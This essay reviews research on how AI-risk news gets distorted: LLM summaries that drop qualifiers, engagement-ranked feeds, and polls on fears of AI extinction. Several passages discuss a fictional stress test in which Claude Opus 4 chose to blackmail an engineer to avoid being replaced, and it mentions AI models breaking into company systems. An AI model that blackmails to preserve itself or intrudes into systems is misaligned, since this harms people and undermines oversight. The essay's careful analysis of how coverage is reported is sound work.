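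Reassurance can also spread faster than alarm. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, connected players sent each other "safe" and "danger" signals while a disaster might be coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when the safe signals were false. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that this changed with experience. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but true warnings spread further in later rounds. Players in these games were reacting to a danger to themselves, unlike most people who retell a news story.

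### How language models broaden a finding

AI assistants are now amplification stations too, and they drop qualifiers when they retell a source, even when they have access to the full text.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a finding: dropping the limits on who or what it applied to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into advice. For example, one abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind. ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turns the result of one experiment into a general claim about coffee.

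The models differed greatly. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how much higher this share was among the models' summaries, in percentage points.

| Model | Asked for a summary | Also told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | Not tested |
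| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Most of the models did worse when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee are unsure why, and the effect may be specific to the wording of their instruction not to "introduce any inaccuracies".

They also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. Because the experts were writing for other specialists, the result does not show that models do worse than journalists.

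Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. If a drug worked in a large and representative trial, "the drug works" may be a reasonable summary. Switching to the present tense is riskier with a stress test, because it turns "Claude blackmailed an engineer", an event in a constructed situation, into "Claude blackmails engineers", which describes a habit.

Models make mistakes when summarising news as well as science. Peters and Chin-Yee cite tests in which GPT models misrepresented the news in 15% of cases, Perplexity in 17%, Microsoft's Copilot in 27% and Google's Gemini in 34%. Those figures are from early 2025 or before, and the companies have since replaced the models behind these assistants.

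### Newer models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether more recent models preserve how certain a sentence sounds when they rewrite it. They gave models 397 scientific findings and asked for either a paraphrase or a version suitable for The New York Times. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Its judgments were closer to the human average than a typical reader's were, but readers often disagreed with one another, so no single verdict is very reliable.

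In their news-style versions, the five main models changed the certainty of 44% to 75% of the findings. By the same judge's assessment, human-written news stories about the findings changed the certainty of only 24%. The comparison is rough because the human stories came from real publications rather than being written for this exercise.

The largest model tested from each of three companies also changed many findings, though in different directions:

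| Model | Sounded more certain | Sounded less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them, so readers who expect every AI summary to exaggerate would misread many of its summaries.

Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions about accuracy, reduced the changes in news-style versions from 64% to 42% on average. These instructions also made overstatement and understatement about equally common, but any particular sentence may still be wrong in either direction.

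The two studies had conflicting results on "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at zero than at their usual setting. The studies used different models and measured different things, so no single setting is clearly safer.

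Repeated rewriting sometimes made claims sound even more certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a sentence from a radiology report, the result sounded more certain than the original 20% of the time, rising to 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first step. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with older models and found that loose instructions, such as asking a model to take inspiration from a text, pulled the results further towards a common pattern than instructions to rephrase it. An AI assistant told to "write something engaging" about a safety paper would therefore probably drift further than one told to restate it.

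A model can also lose a paper's qualifiers when it reads only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion. The study used only one model and one publisher's journals. But when a paper is behind a paywall, an assistant can often read only the abstract.

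A model may state a limitation and then draw a conclusion that doesn't account for it. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes GPT-5 stating that no randomised trial had tested a certain shoulder operation, then answering "yes" when asked whether the operation works. The correct answer was "no evidence".

Results are better for some narrower tasks. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared experts' summaries of a medical consensus document with summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0, and found no significant differences. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, models answered set questions about cancer papers. Distortions were rare and mostly came from smaller models, while omissions were more common.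 A similar set of questions for AI safety papers could cover whether the scenario was fictional, what options the model had and what the percentage counts, so that these details could not be left out of a summary unnoticed.

### A prediction for one sentence

The following sentence condenses the Claude Opus 4 system card's account of the blackmail test:

In a fictional test where its only options were to blackmail an engineer or accept being replaced, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs. It strongly preferred ethical appeals when it had other options, and the blackmail did not seem to reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

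None of the experiments used this sentence. The table lists predictions of what would change first if people or models retold it, based on each study's findings with other material.

| Study | What would probably change first | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Moussaïd and colleagues | The ethical appeals disappear | Mostly bad news remains |
| Bebbington and colleagues | "Did not seem to" takes on a darker meaning | Readers suspect that the company is hiding something |
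| Jagiello and Hills | The favourable clauses disappear, and rereading the system card restores the conditions but not the tone | An accurate but darker account |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | "In a fictional test" and "in 84% of runs" disappear | "Claude Opus 4 blackmails engineers" |
| Belem and colleagues | "Seem to" disappears | "This does not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use" |

The last change would make the sentence too reassuring, because it would present the system card's impression of ordinary use as an established fact.

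The real coverage only partly fits these predictions. All six headlines about the test omitted the fictional setting, as Peters and Chin-Yee's results would suggest, but lack of space could explain that equally well. Axios, however, kept a favourable detail, the model's milder first efforts. A researcher counting positive and negative statements would therefore have found some balance in its article, even though it left out the two-option condition.

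## Studies of how social media feeds rank and spread news

On most social media platforms, software largely determines who sees a post, and critics suspect that it favours alarming stories about AI. Their suspicion combines three claims: users prefer to share such stories, the software shows them to more people than a chronological feed would, and publishers respond by producing more of them. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, if users share alarming articles more often, even an unranked feed would contain many of them.

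### How a feed scores a story

Engagement ranking orders a feed by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching. It has four steps:

1. The software collects posts from accounts the user follows and, on many platforms, from accounts the user does not follow.
2. It uses past behaviour to predict how likely the user is to take each kind of action on each post.
3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
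4. It sorts the posts by their totals.

In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the weights it uses to rank posts, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. Social Media Today reports that copying a post's link counts for about 20 points, a reply for about 5, and a like for half a point.

Suppose a feed uses X's weights for copied links and replies, and an invented weight of half a point for a click. It has two posts about the same stress test. One explains how the test worked, and the other announces that AI will soon blackmail everyone. The table shows invented predictions for every 1,000 people who see each post.

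| Action | Points per action | Explanation | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.5 | 60 clicks, 30 points | 30 clicks, 15 points |
| Reply | 5 | 4 replies, 20 points | 30 replies, 150 points |
| Copied link | 20 | 2 copies, 40 points | 1 copy, 20 points |
| Total | | 90 points | 185 points |

The provocative story scores twice as high, although half as many people open it or copy its link. This formula adds 5 points for each reply regardless of its content, so readers who reply to correct the story push it up the feed.

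The order depends heavily on the weights. If a reply were worth less than about 1.35 points, the explanation would come first. It would also come first if eight people copied its link instead of two. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* reports that the formula Twitter released in 2023 gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet". If each complaint subtracted 50 points and two people in 1,000 complained about the provocation, its score would fall to 85.

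Platforms change their weights often, so a finding about one year's feed may not hold the next. Researchers also can't tell from published weights alone which stories benefit, because that depends on what the software predicts for each user. In January 2026, X released an earlier version of its code without the weights, and researchers told Engadget that the release was of little use for understanding how the platform works.

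### What people share

In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to 95,282 articles that the Daily Mail, the Guardian, The New York Times and the New York Post published from 2019 to 2021. Negative articles received 91% more posts than comparable articles. The difference was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter, or 61% when they included retweets.

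This is a far stronger preference than the Upworthy trials found for negative words, and it could change the mix of stories considerably. About 33% of the North American AI articles in Piper and Pearman's sample were negative. If users shared AI articles the way they shared the articles in Watson's data, negative ones would make up nearly half of the links:

(0.331 × 1.91) ÷ (0.331 × 1.91 + 0.669) ≈ 0.49

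Watson and colleagues' finding that negative articles get more shares may not hold for news about AI, because the articles they studied predate ChatGPT and the effect varied by subject. Negative articles about politics and world news generally got more shares, while the results for sport were mixed. The researchers adjusted for many characteristics of the articles, but people may still have shared the negative ones because they covered more important events.

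Other research doesn't show a consistent preference for negative news. Talaga's team found fewer reactions to negative posts by news organisations on Facebook. *Credibility and shareworthiness of negative news* (2024), an experiment in which 696 people rated news items, found no straightforward pattern.

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that about 75% of forwarded links were shared by people who had not clicked on them. Politically extreme articles, and those that matched the user's own politics, received more of these shares than neutral ones.

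The figure may not apply to every link, because the sample consisted of widely shared links, according to Penn State, where the team was based. Some users may also have read the article elsewhere. But even if the true figure were only 50%, many people who share a story would never see a qualifier in its second paragraph.

### What ranking adds

To separate the effect of ranking from users' own choices, researchers compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the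 person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

The ranked tweets were more emotional. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings normally vary.

| Emotion | Expressed in the tweet | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.27 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.09 |

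If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would express more anger than about 68% of the chronological tweets and more anxiety than about 59%. On these figures, Twitter's ranking would have favoured a story that makes readers angry at an AI company over one that only frightens them.

When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one, users rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated the ranked political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets (by 0.18 standard deviations).

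*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. The researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared each person's two feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) explains that people engage more with posts they disagree with, which the algorithm treats as interest. A user who keeps replying to warnings about AI to call them nonsense might therefore see more of them.

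X's ranking also reduces the share of news in the feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected about 270,000 posts from chronological feeds and about as many from ranked feeds in the summer of 2023. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% of those in the ranked ones. Posts by political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and posts by entertainment accounts also became more common. The ranking may therefore affect AI news more by replacing newspaper stories with other people's posts about them than by choosing the most alarming story. Those posts could be worse than the original story or better, since a safety researcher's thread may include conditions that every newspaper omitted.

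For an experiment described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), William Brady and his colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky, which, unlike X, lets outsiders do so. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, when events gave people more to be outraged about. If engagement ranking affects AI posts similarly, an audit in a quiet month would understate its effect during a week like the one after Coxon's resignation.

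*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that political posts on X attracted more engagement than other posts, but that strongly hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Ranking might similarly promote posts about AI without favouring the most frightening ones.

### What ranking does to users

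Piccardi and colleagues tested whether the number of angry posts in a feed affects what people think, in an experiment with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. It moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added about 11 of them a day for another, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

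After a week, people who saw less hostility felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys placed in the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 among people who saw less hostility and rose by about 5 among those who saw more. The change in emotions was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. These results show that the content of a feed can affect people, but not that X's own ranking does, because the researchers chose which posts to move.

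The best-known evidence against a large effect comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the platforms' owner, to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

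Gauthier and colleagues suggest that an experiment that only switches off a feed's ranking can miss effects the ranking has already had. They randomly assigned 4,965 X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the ranking on and switching it off. Switching it on moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected how users felt about the two parties.

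The likely explanation is that people followed activist accounts the ranked feed had shown them and kept following them, so their chronological feeds also contained those accounts' posts. But people who had originally chosen a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. If the explanation is right, someone who discovers an account devoted to AI doom, or to mocking it, through a ranked feed would keep seeing its posts after turning the ranking off.

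*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants, who used these sites on a computer, had either their normal feeds or one of the alternatives. One alternative added stories from 95 credible news sources, and others promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook and Reddit fell by similar amounts.

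The alternative feeds had no detectable effect on news knowledge, the result most relevant to public understanding. But only one of the five, which added news, was designed to improve news knowledge, and the main analysis pooled them all, which could have hidden a benefit from that feed. Participants could also still see their usual feeds on their phones, which the experiment did not change.

Ranking could still be harmful despite these small effects. Most of the experiments measured feelings about political parties, which people form over many years. Few people have such settled views about AI stress tests, so a misleading post may sway them more.

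### What publishers produce in response

Publishers who learn which stories spread may write more of them, which could change the whole supply of news. Watson and colleagues propose that journalists who see their negative articles spread further will write more negative ones, but they did not measure whether this happens.

Any effect of ranking on how publishers write would be hard to detect by comparing ranked and chronological feeds. If ranking led every newspaper to write more frightening headlines, the chronological feed would fill with them too, and the difference between the feeds would shrink even though ranking had caused the change in both. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison misses this effect. Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand people also miss it, since no publisher would rewrite its headlines for so small an audience.

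The German newspapers that use more emotional headlines online than in print may be responding to social media or to clicks on their own websites. A change in a platform's ranking formula would offer a better test of social media's influence. If X sharply reduced the weight its formula gives to replies, researchers could check whether publishers' posts on X became less provocative while their posts elsewhere stayed the same. However, the incentive on X may be weak, because its ranked feed contained few posts from news organisations in 2023.

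Ranking a feed by engagement may not always increase engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed on X and found that it would have raised engagement in about a third of the months studied. A publisher trying to learn what the ranking rewards would have to keep relearning it as it changed.

### The view counts of the Coxon thread

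People who believe that feeds promote AI alarm often point to view counts, and Jacob Coxon's resignation thread had an unusually high one. Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, reported 104 million views the day after Coxon posted it, although the post embedded in the same newsletter shows 70 million. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reported 169 million on September 13. By paddo's figures, Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, in which he complained that safety had taken second place to products, reached 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million.

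If X's ranking simply favoured warnings from departing researchers, all three should have done well. Coxon's wording was more frightening than Leike's, which might explain part of the difference, but many other things had changed:

- Senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, which paddo considers the main reason the thread spread.
- The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared.
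- Three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes.
- AI models had broken into real companies' systems that summer.
- X may have changed its weights since the earlier resignations.

Several of these would increase both public interest and the thread's ranking. Evan Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct gave people a reason to care about the thread, and it was also the kind of engagement that X's formula counts. Readers cannot tell from the final view count how much each effect contributed.

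The like counts offer only ambiguous evidence. The embedded post had 463,000 likes at 70 million views, or 6.6 likes per 1,000 views. By September 13 it had 790,000 likes at 169 million views, so the additional 99 million views brought only about 3.3 likes per 1,000, half the earlier rate. The rate could have fallen because X pushed the post to people who were less interested in it, or because interested people came back to a famous post they had already liked and were counted as new views.

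X could do much better with its own records. It could count the views from Coxon's followers, from followers of people who had shared the thread, from recommendations to everyone else, and from links on other sites. It could then estimate how many people would have seen the thread in a chronological feed. This would still leave out people who heard about the thread from someone who had seen it in a ranked feed.

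### Whether feeds favour alarming AI stories

The claim remains an inference because the feed studies described here measured emotion, hostility, values and politics, and did not report separate results for AI stories. They make it plausible that engagement ranking promotes AI posts that provoke anger. The evidence is weaker that it promotes posts that are merely frightening, and weaker still that it favours inaccurate posts over accurate ones, which none of these comparisons tested.

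Milli and colleagues note that studies found viewers often reached politically extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other sites. This suggests that many viewers had gone looking for the channels, whereas many people had earlier believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extreme videos step by step. People who see a lot of posts about AI doom in their feeds may likewise have followed the accounts that post them.

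Findings from X may not apply to other platforms. For instance, a feed that ranks posts mainly by watch time could favour a calm 20-minute explanation over an outrageous sentence that gets many replies.

An audit of AI stories could use Milli's method, but it would need far more posts. The 806 participants in that study provided about 8,000 tweets from each feed. If, hypothetically, one tweet in 100 were about AI, each feed would contain about 80 AI tweets, and chance alone could easily produce a ten-percentage-point difference between the feeds in the share that were alarming.

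The posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected would be a better start. If the same share, one in 100, were about AI, they would include roughly 2,700 AI posts from each feed, probably enough to detect a difference of five or six points. Researchers could ask readers to rate how alarming each post was, then check the posts about safety research against the original papers. The result would describe X's feed only as it was in 2023, when the data were collected, but it would test the claim on posts about AI instead of politics.

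## Polls and experiments on what readers believe about AI risk

Even if an audit found that X fills its users' feeds with alarming posts about AI, those users might not believe them. Experiments that randomly assign people different stories have found that a few alarming headlines slightly change some opinions. Polls find that most Americans are concerned that AI could threaten humanity, but the polls can't show how much of this concern comes from the news or whether it is based on a mistake.

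### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics often complain that stories about AI causing human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

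Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the sets would differ in subject but not in style.

The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, and ratings on it rose by 0.31 points. This last increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

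In their abstract, Hoes and Gilardi describe this as an increase in "concerns for catastrophic risks", but the consistent effect was on beliefs about what AI is capable of. Someone can think AI capable of a catastrophe and still consider one unlikely. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi combined the two beliefs by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They noticed the flaw and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

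The experiments found no consistent evidence that headlines about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. People in that experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

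*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the result as a rebuttal of the distraction argument. It also quotes Hoes's announcement that people care more about current threats than "sci-fi doom", and objects to the phrase. But if Hoes was dismissive of extinction fears, she had no obvious motive to find that extinction stories don't distract from current threats, which makes the finding a little more credible.

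The experiments measured what individuals think, and a person can worry about extinction and present harms at once. They did not test Bode's complaint that extinction stories displace coverage of present harms.

### Longer warnings and humanlike language

In one part of a study by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI's effect on society was less positive, and they had less confidence that testing could make it safe.

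Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These numbers do not measure the size of the change, so a headline saying that the articles made people "147,000 times" more worried would be wrong.

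The result for society is more reliable than the one for safety testing because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing were different the second time, and everyone got the two sets in the same order, so some of the apparent loss of confidence could come from the second set of questions. The result for fear of losing control over AI was inconclusive, although one might expect such articles to increase that fear most.

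The main part of the study tested the effect of describing AI in human terms, which Columbia Journalism Review and others blame for misleading the public. Another 718 people read one of two versions of a neutral explanation of chatbots or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to most of the opinions measured. This is evidence against a large immediate effect, but Hou and colleagues acknowledge that years of exposure to such language might still have an effect.

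A public talk produced a change that sounds much larger. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard and answered questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

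The median estimate rose by 20 points, but 61% of the 89 listeners did not change their answer, and the average rose by only 6 points. The survey offered wide bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median is the middle person's band, so a few people crossing a boundary can move it by 20 points.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, there was no comparison group, and the speaker helped write the paper. The most interesting result is the difference between newcomers and experts. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that hearing the argument for the first time changes people's estimates more than hearing it again.

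Campaigners have tested which warnings persuade people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damaged mental health, raise concern more effectively than warnings about extinction. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have reason to look for messages that increase concern. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

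### What a headline does to memory

Many readers of the blackmail stories could have learned from the article that the engineer was fictional, but they may not have remembered it. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) found that headlines that were true but emphasised a secondary point affected what people remembered and concluded after reading the article.

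Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes an experiment in which 51 students read invented news stories, including one in which burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over the long term. Half the students saw the accurate headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and half saw the misleading "Number of Burglaries Going Up". Students given accurate headlines scored 58% on a later quiz, and those given misleading ones scored 46%. Pacific Standard calls this "12 percent worse", but the gap is 12 percentage points, or about a fifth of the higher score.

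The damage depended on the kind of article. *How headlines sometimes matter* (Lumley, 2014) quotes a New Yorker account in which readers of factual stories forgot details that conflicted with the headline but still drew sound conclusions. Readers of opinion pieces drew worse conclusions. Those who had seen a headline about the dangers of genetically modified food predicted much higher health costs than the evidence supported.

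If AI stories work the same way, someone who reads a news report about the blackmail test might remember the threat but forget that the company was fictional. Someone who reads a column about extinction might remember it well and still overestimate the risk.

Later experiments have given mixed results. In a 2021 experiment with 138 students, misleading headlines did not affect memory, although one about stem cells led readers to worse conclusions. Smoak, Barideaux and Christ found in *Framing the News* (2026) that a negative headline on an article about censorship did not change readers' impressions of it. A mismatch in tone between headline and article affected comprehension in one sample of students but not in another.

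Smoak and colleagues also summarise a study closer to science news, *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*. Readers understood an article better under an accurate headline than under an exaggerated one, such as "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer". Correct information in the article did not undo the exaggerated headline's effect.

Participants in such experiments probably read more carefully than most people. In their first experiment, Smoak and colleagues made everyone spend at least three minutes on a 222-word article.

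### What the polls asked

On September 30, 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Six months earlier, a YouGov poll, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, had found that only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

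These two figures do not measure a change in concern, though a careless reporter could use them to claim that concern nearly doubled in six months. YouGov asked about a technology that "will cause the end of the human race", without singling out AI, while Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially" threaten survival. Far more people can be concerned about a potential threat than about a certain end.

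"Concerned" is ambiguous too. Someone who thinks extinction would be the worst thing that could happen, but that AI is very unlikely to cause it, could tell a pollster they are "very" concerned because of the outcome or "not very" concerned because of the odds.

Questions about likelihood avoid that problem, but respondents may interpret the answer options loosely. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. When YouGov asked about several possible causes of extinction in 2023, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The figures were 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God and 25% for an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans expected aliens to kill everyone, so many of them probably took "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible".

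A yes-or-no choice can be just as hard to interpret. On September 10, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people in Britain whether that possibility was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Two people who both put the chance at 5% could reasonably give opposite answers.

The clearest trend is a widening gap between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A separate YouGov poll that month, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

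Alarming news does not by itself explain why liberals became more worried and conservatives did not. The poll figures fit three explanations. Liberals may have seen more alarming news, since liberal-leaning outlets have been more averse to AI. Both groups may have seen similar warnings that only liberals believed, as in Engagious's test. Or liberals may have come to distrust AI for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs.

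### Before and after September 8

To gauge whether the September warnings changed opinion, we can compare Quinnipiac polls from before and after Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8. Both asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. At the end of September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from its March poll.

Americans had already grown more negative about AI before Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reported that a growing number of people thought AI did more harm than good in their daily lives. In June the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs had risen from 64% to 71% in two years. McClain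 and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also describe worry that had been growing for years, including among young adults. A pollster who compared September 2026 with 2024 could therefore credit Coxon with a change that had mostly happened earlier.

YouGov's reports from September seem to contradict Quinnipiac's finding. One headline describes American concerns as "rising quickly", and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain. Both pollsters could be right, because someone who becomes frightened of extinction might still think that AI will be useful at work next week. The question about day-to-day life could therefore miss the kind of worry that the September warnings would cause.

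Even a perfectly matched pair of questions could not separate the effect of the news from the effect of events. Almost everyone who knows that an AI model broke into a company's computers learned it from the news, so a later poll measures their reaction to the break-in and the coverage together. If worry rises, accurate stories about a real incident may have caused the increase, in which case it would not reflect distortion.

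Other things changed between March and September, including the models people used and how close the midterm elections were. Small changes in opinion are also hard to detect, because a difference of up to about four percentage points between two polls of 1,000 people each could easily be due to chance.

Repeated surveys help with part of this problem, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 Americans the same questions in February and March 2026 as it asked another 1,300 or so in June and July. If the center repeats the questions, researchers can check whether opinion changed faster after September than between the first two surveys. A faster change would suggest that something after the summer affected opinion, but it could be the warnings, the coverage or something else.

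### How polls become headlines

News stories about polls lose qualifiers, as stories about experiments do. On September 16, 2026, the Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that most Americans "see risk" that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune carried the report as *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and wrote in its summary line that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a "moderate risk".

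Two days later, Landymore (2026) covered a Politico poll for Futurism in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. According to the page's summary, most Americans accept that AI could destroy humanity. People can believe this without being terrified, just as most people believe a nuclear war could kill them but few spend the day terrified of it.

A poll can support a claim about emotions if it includes a question about them. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a spring survey, 1,099 Americans picked as many words as they liked from a list to describe how they felt about advances in AI. 54% picked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Feelings may well have been stronger in September, but a journalist would need a poll with a similar question to know.

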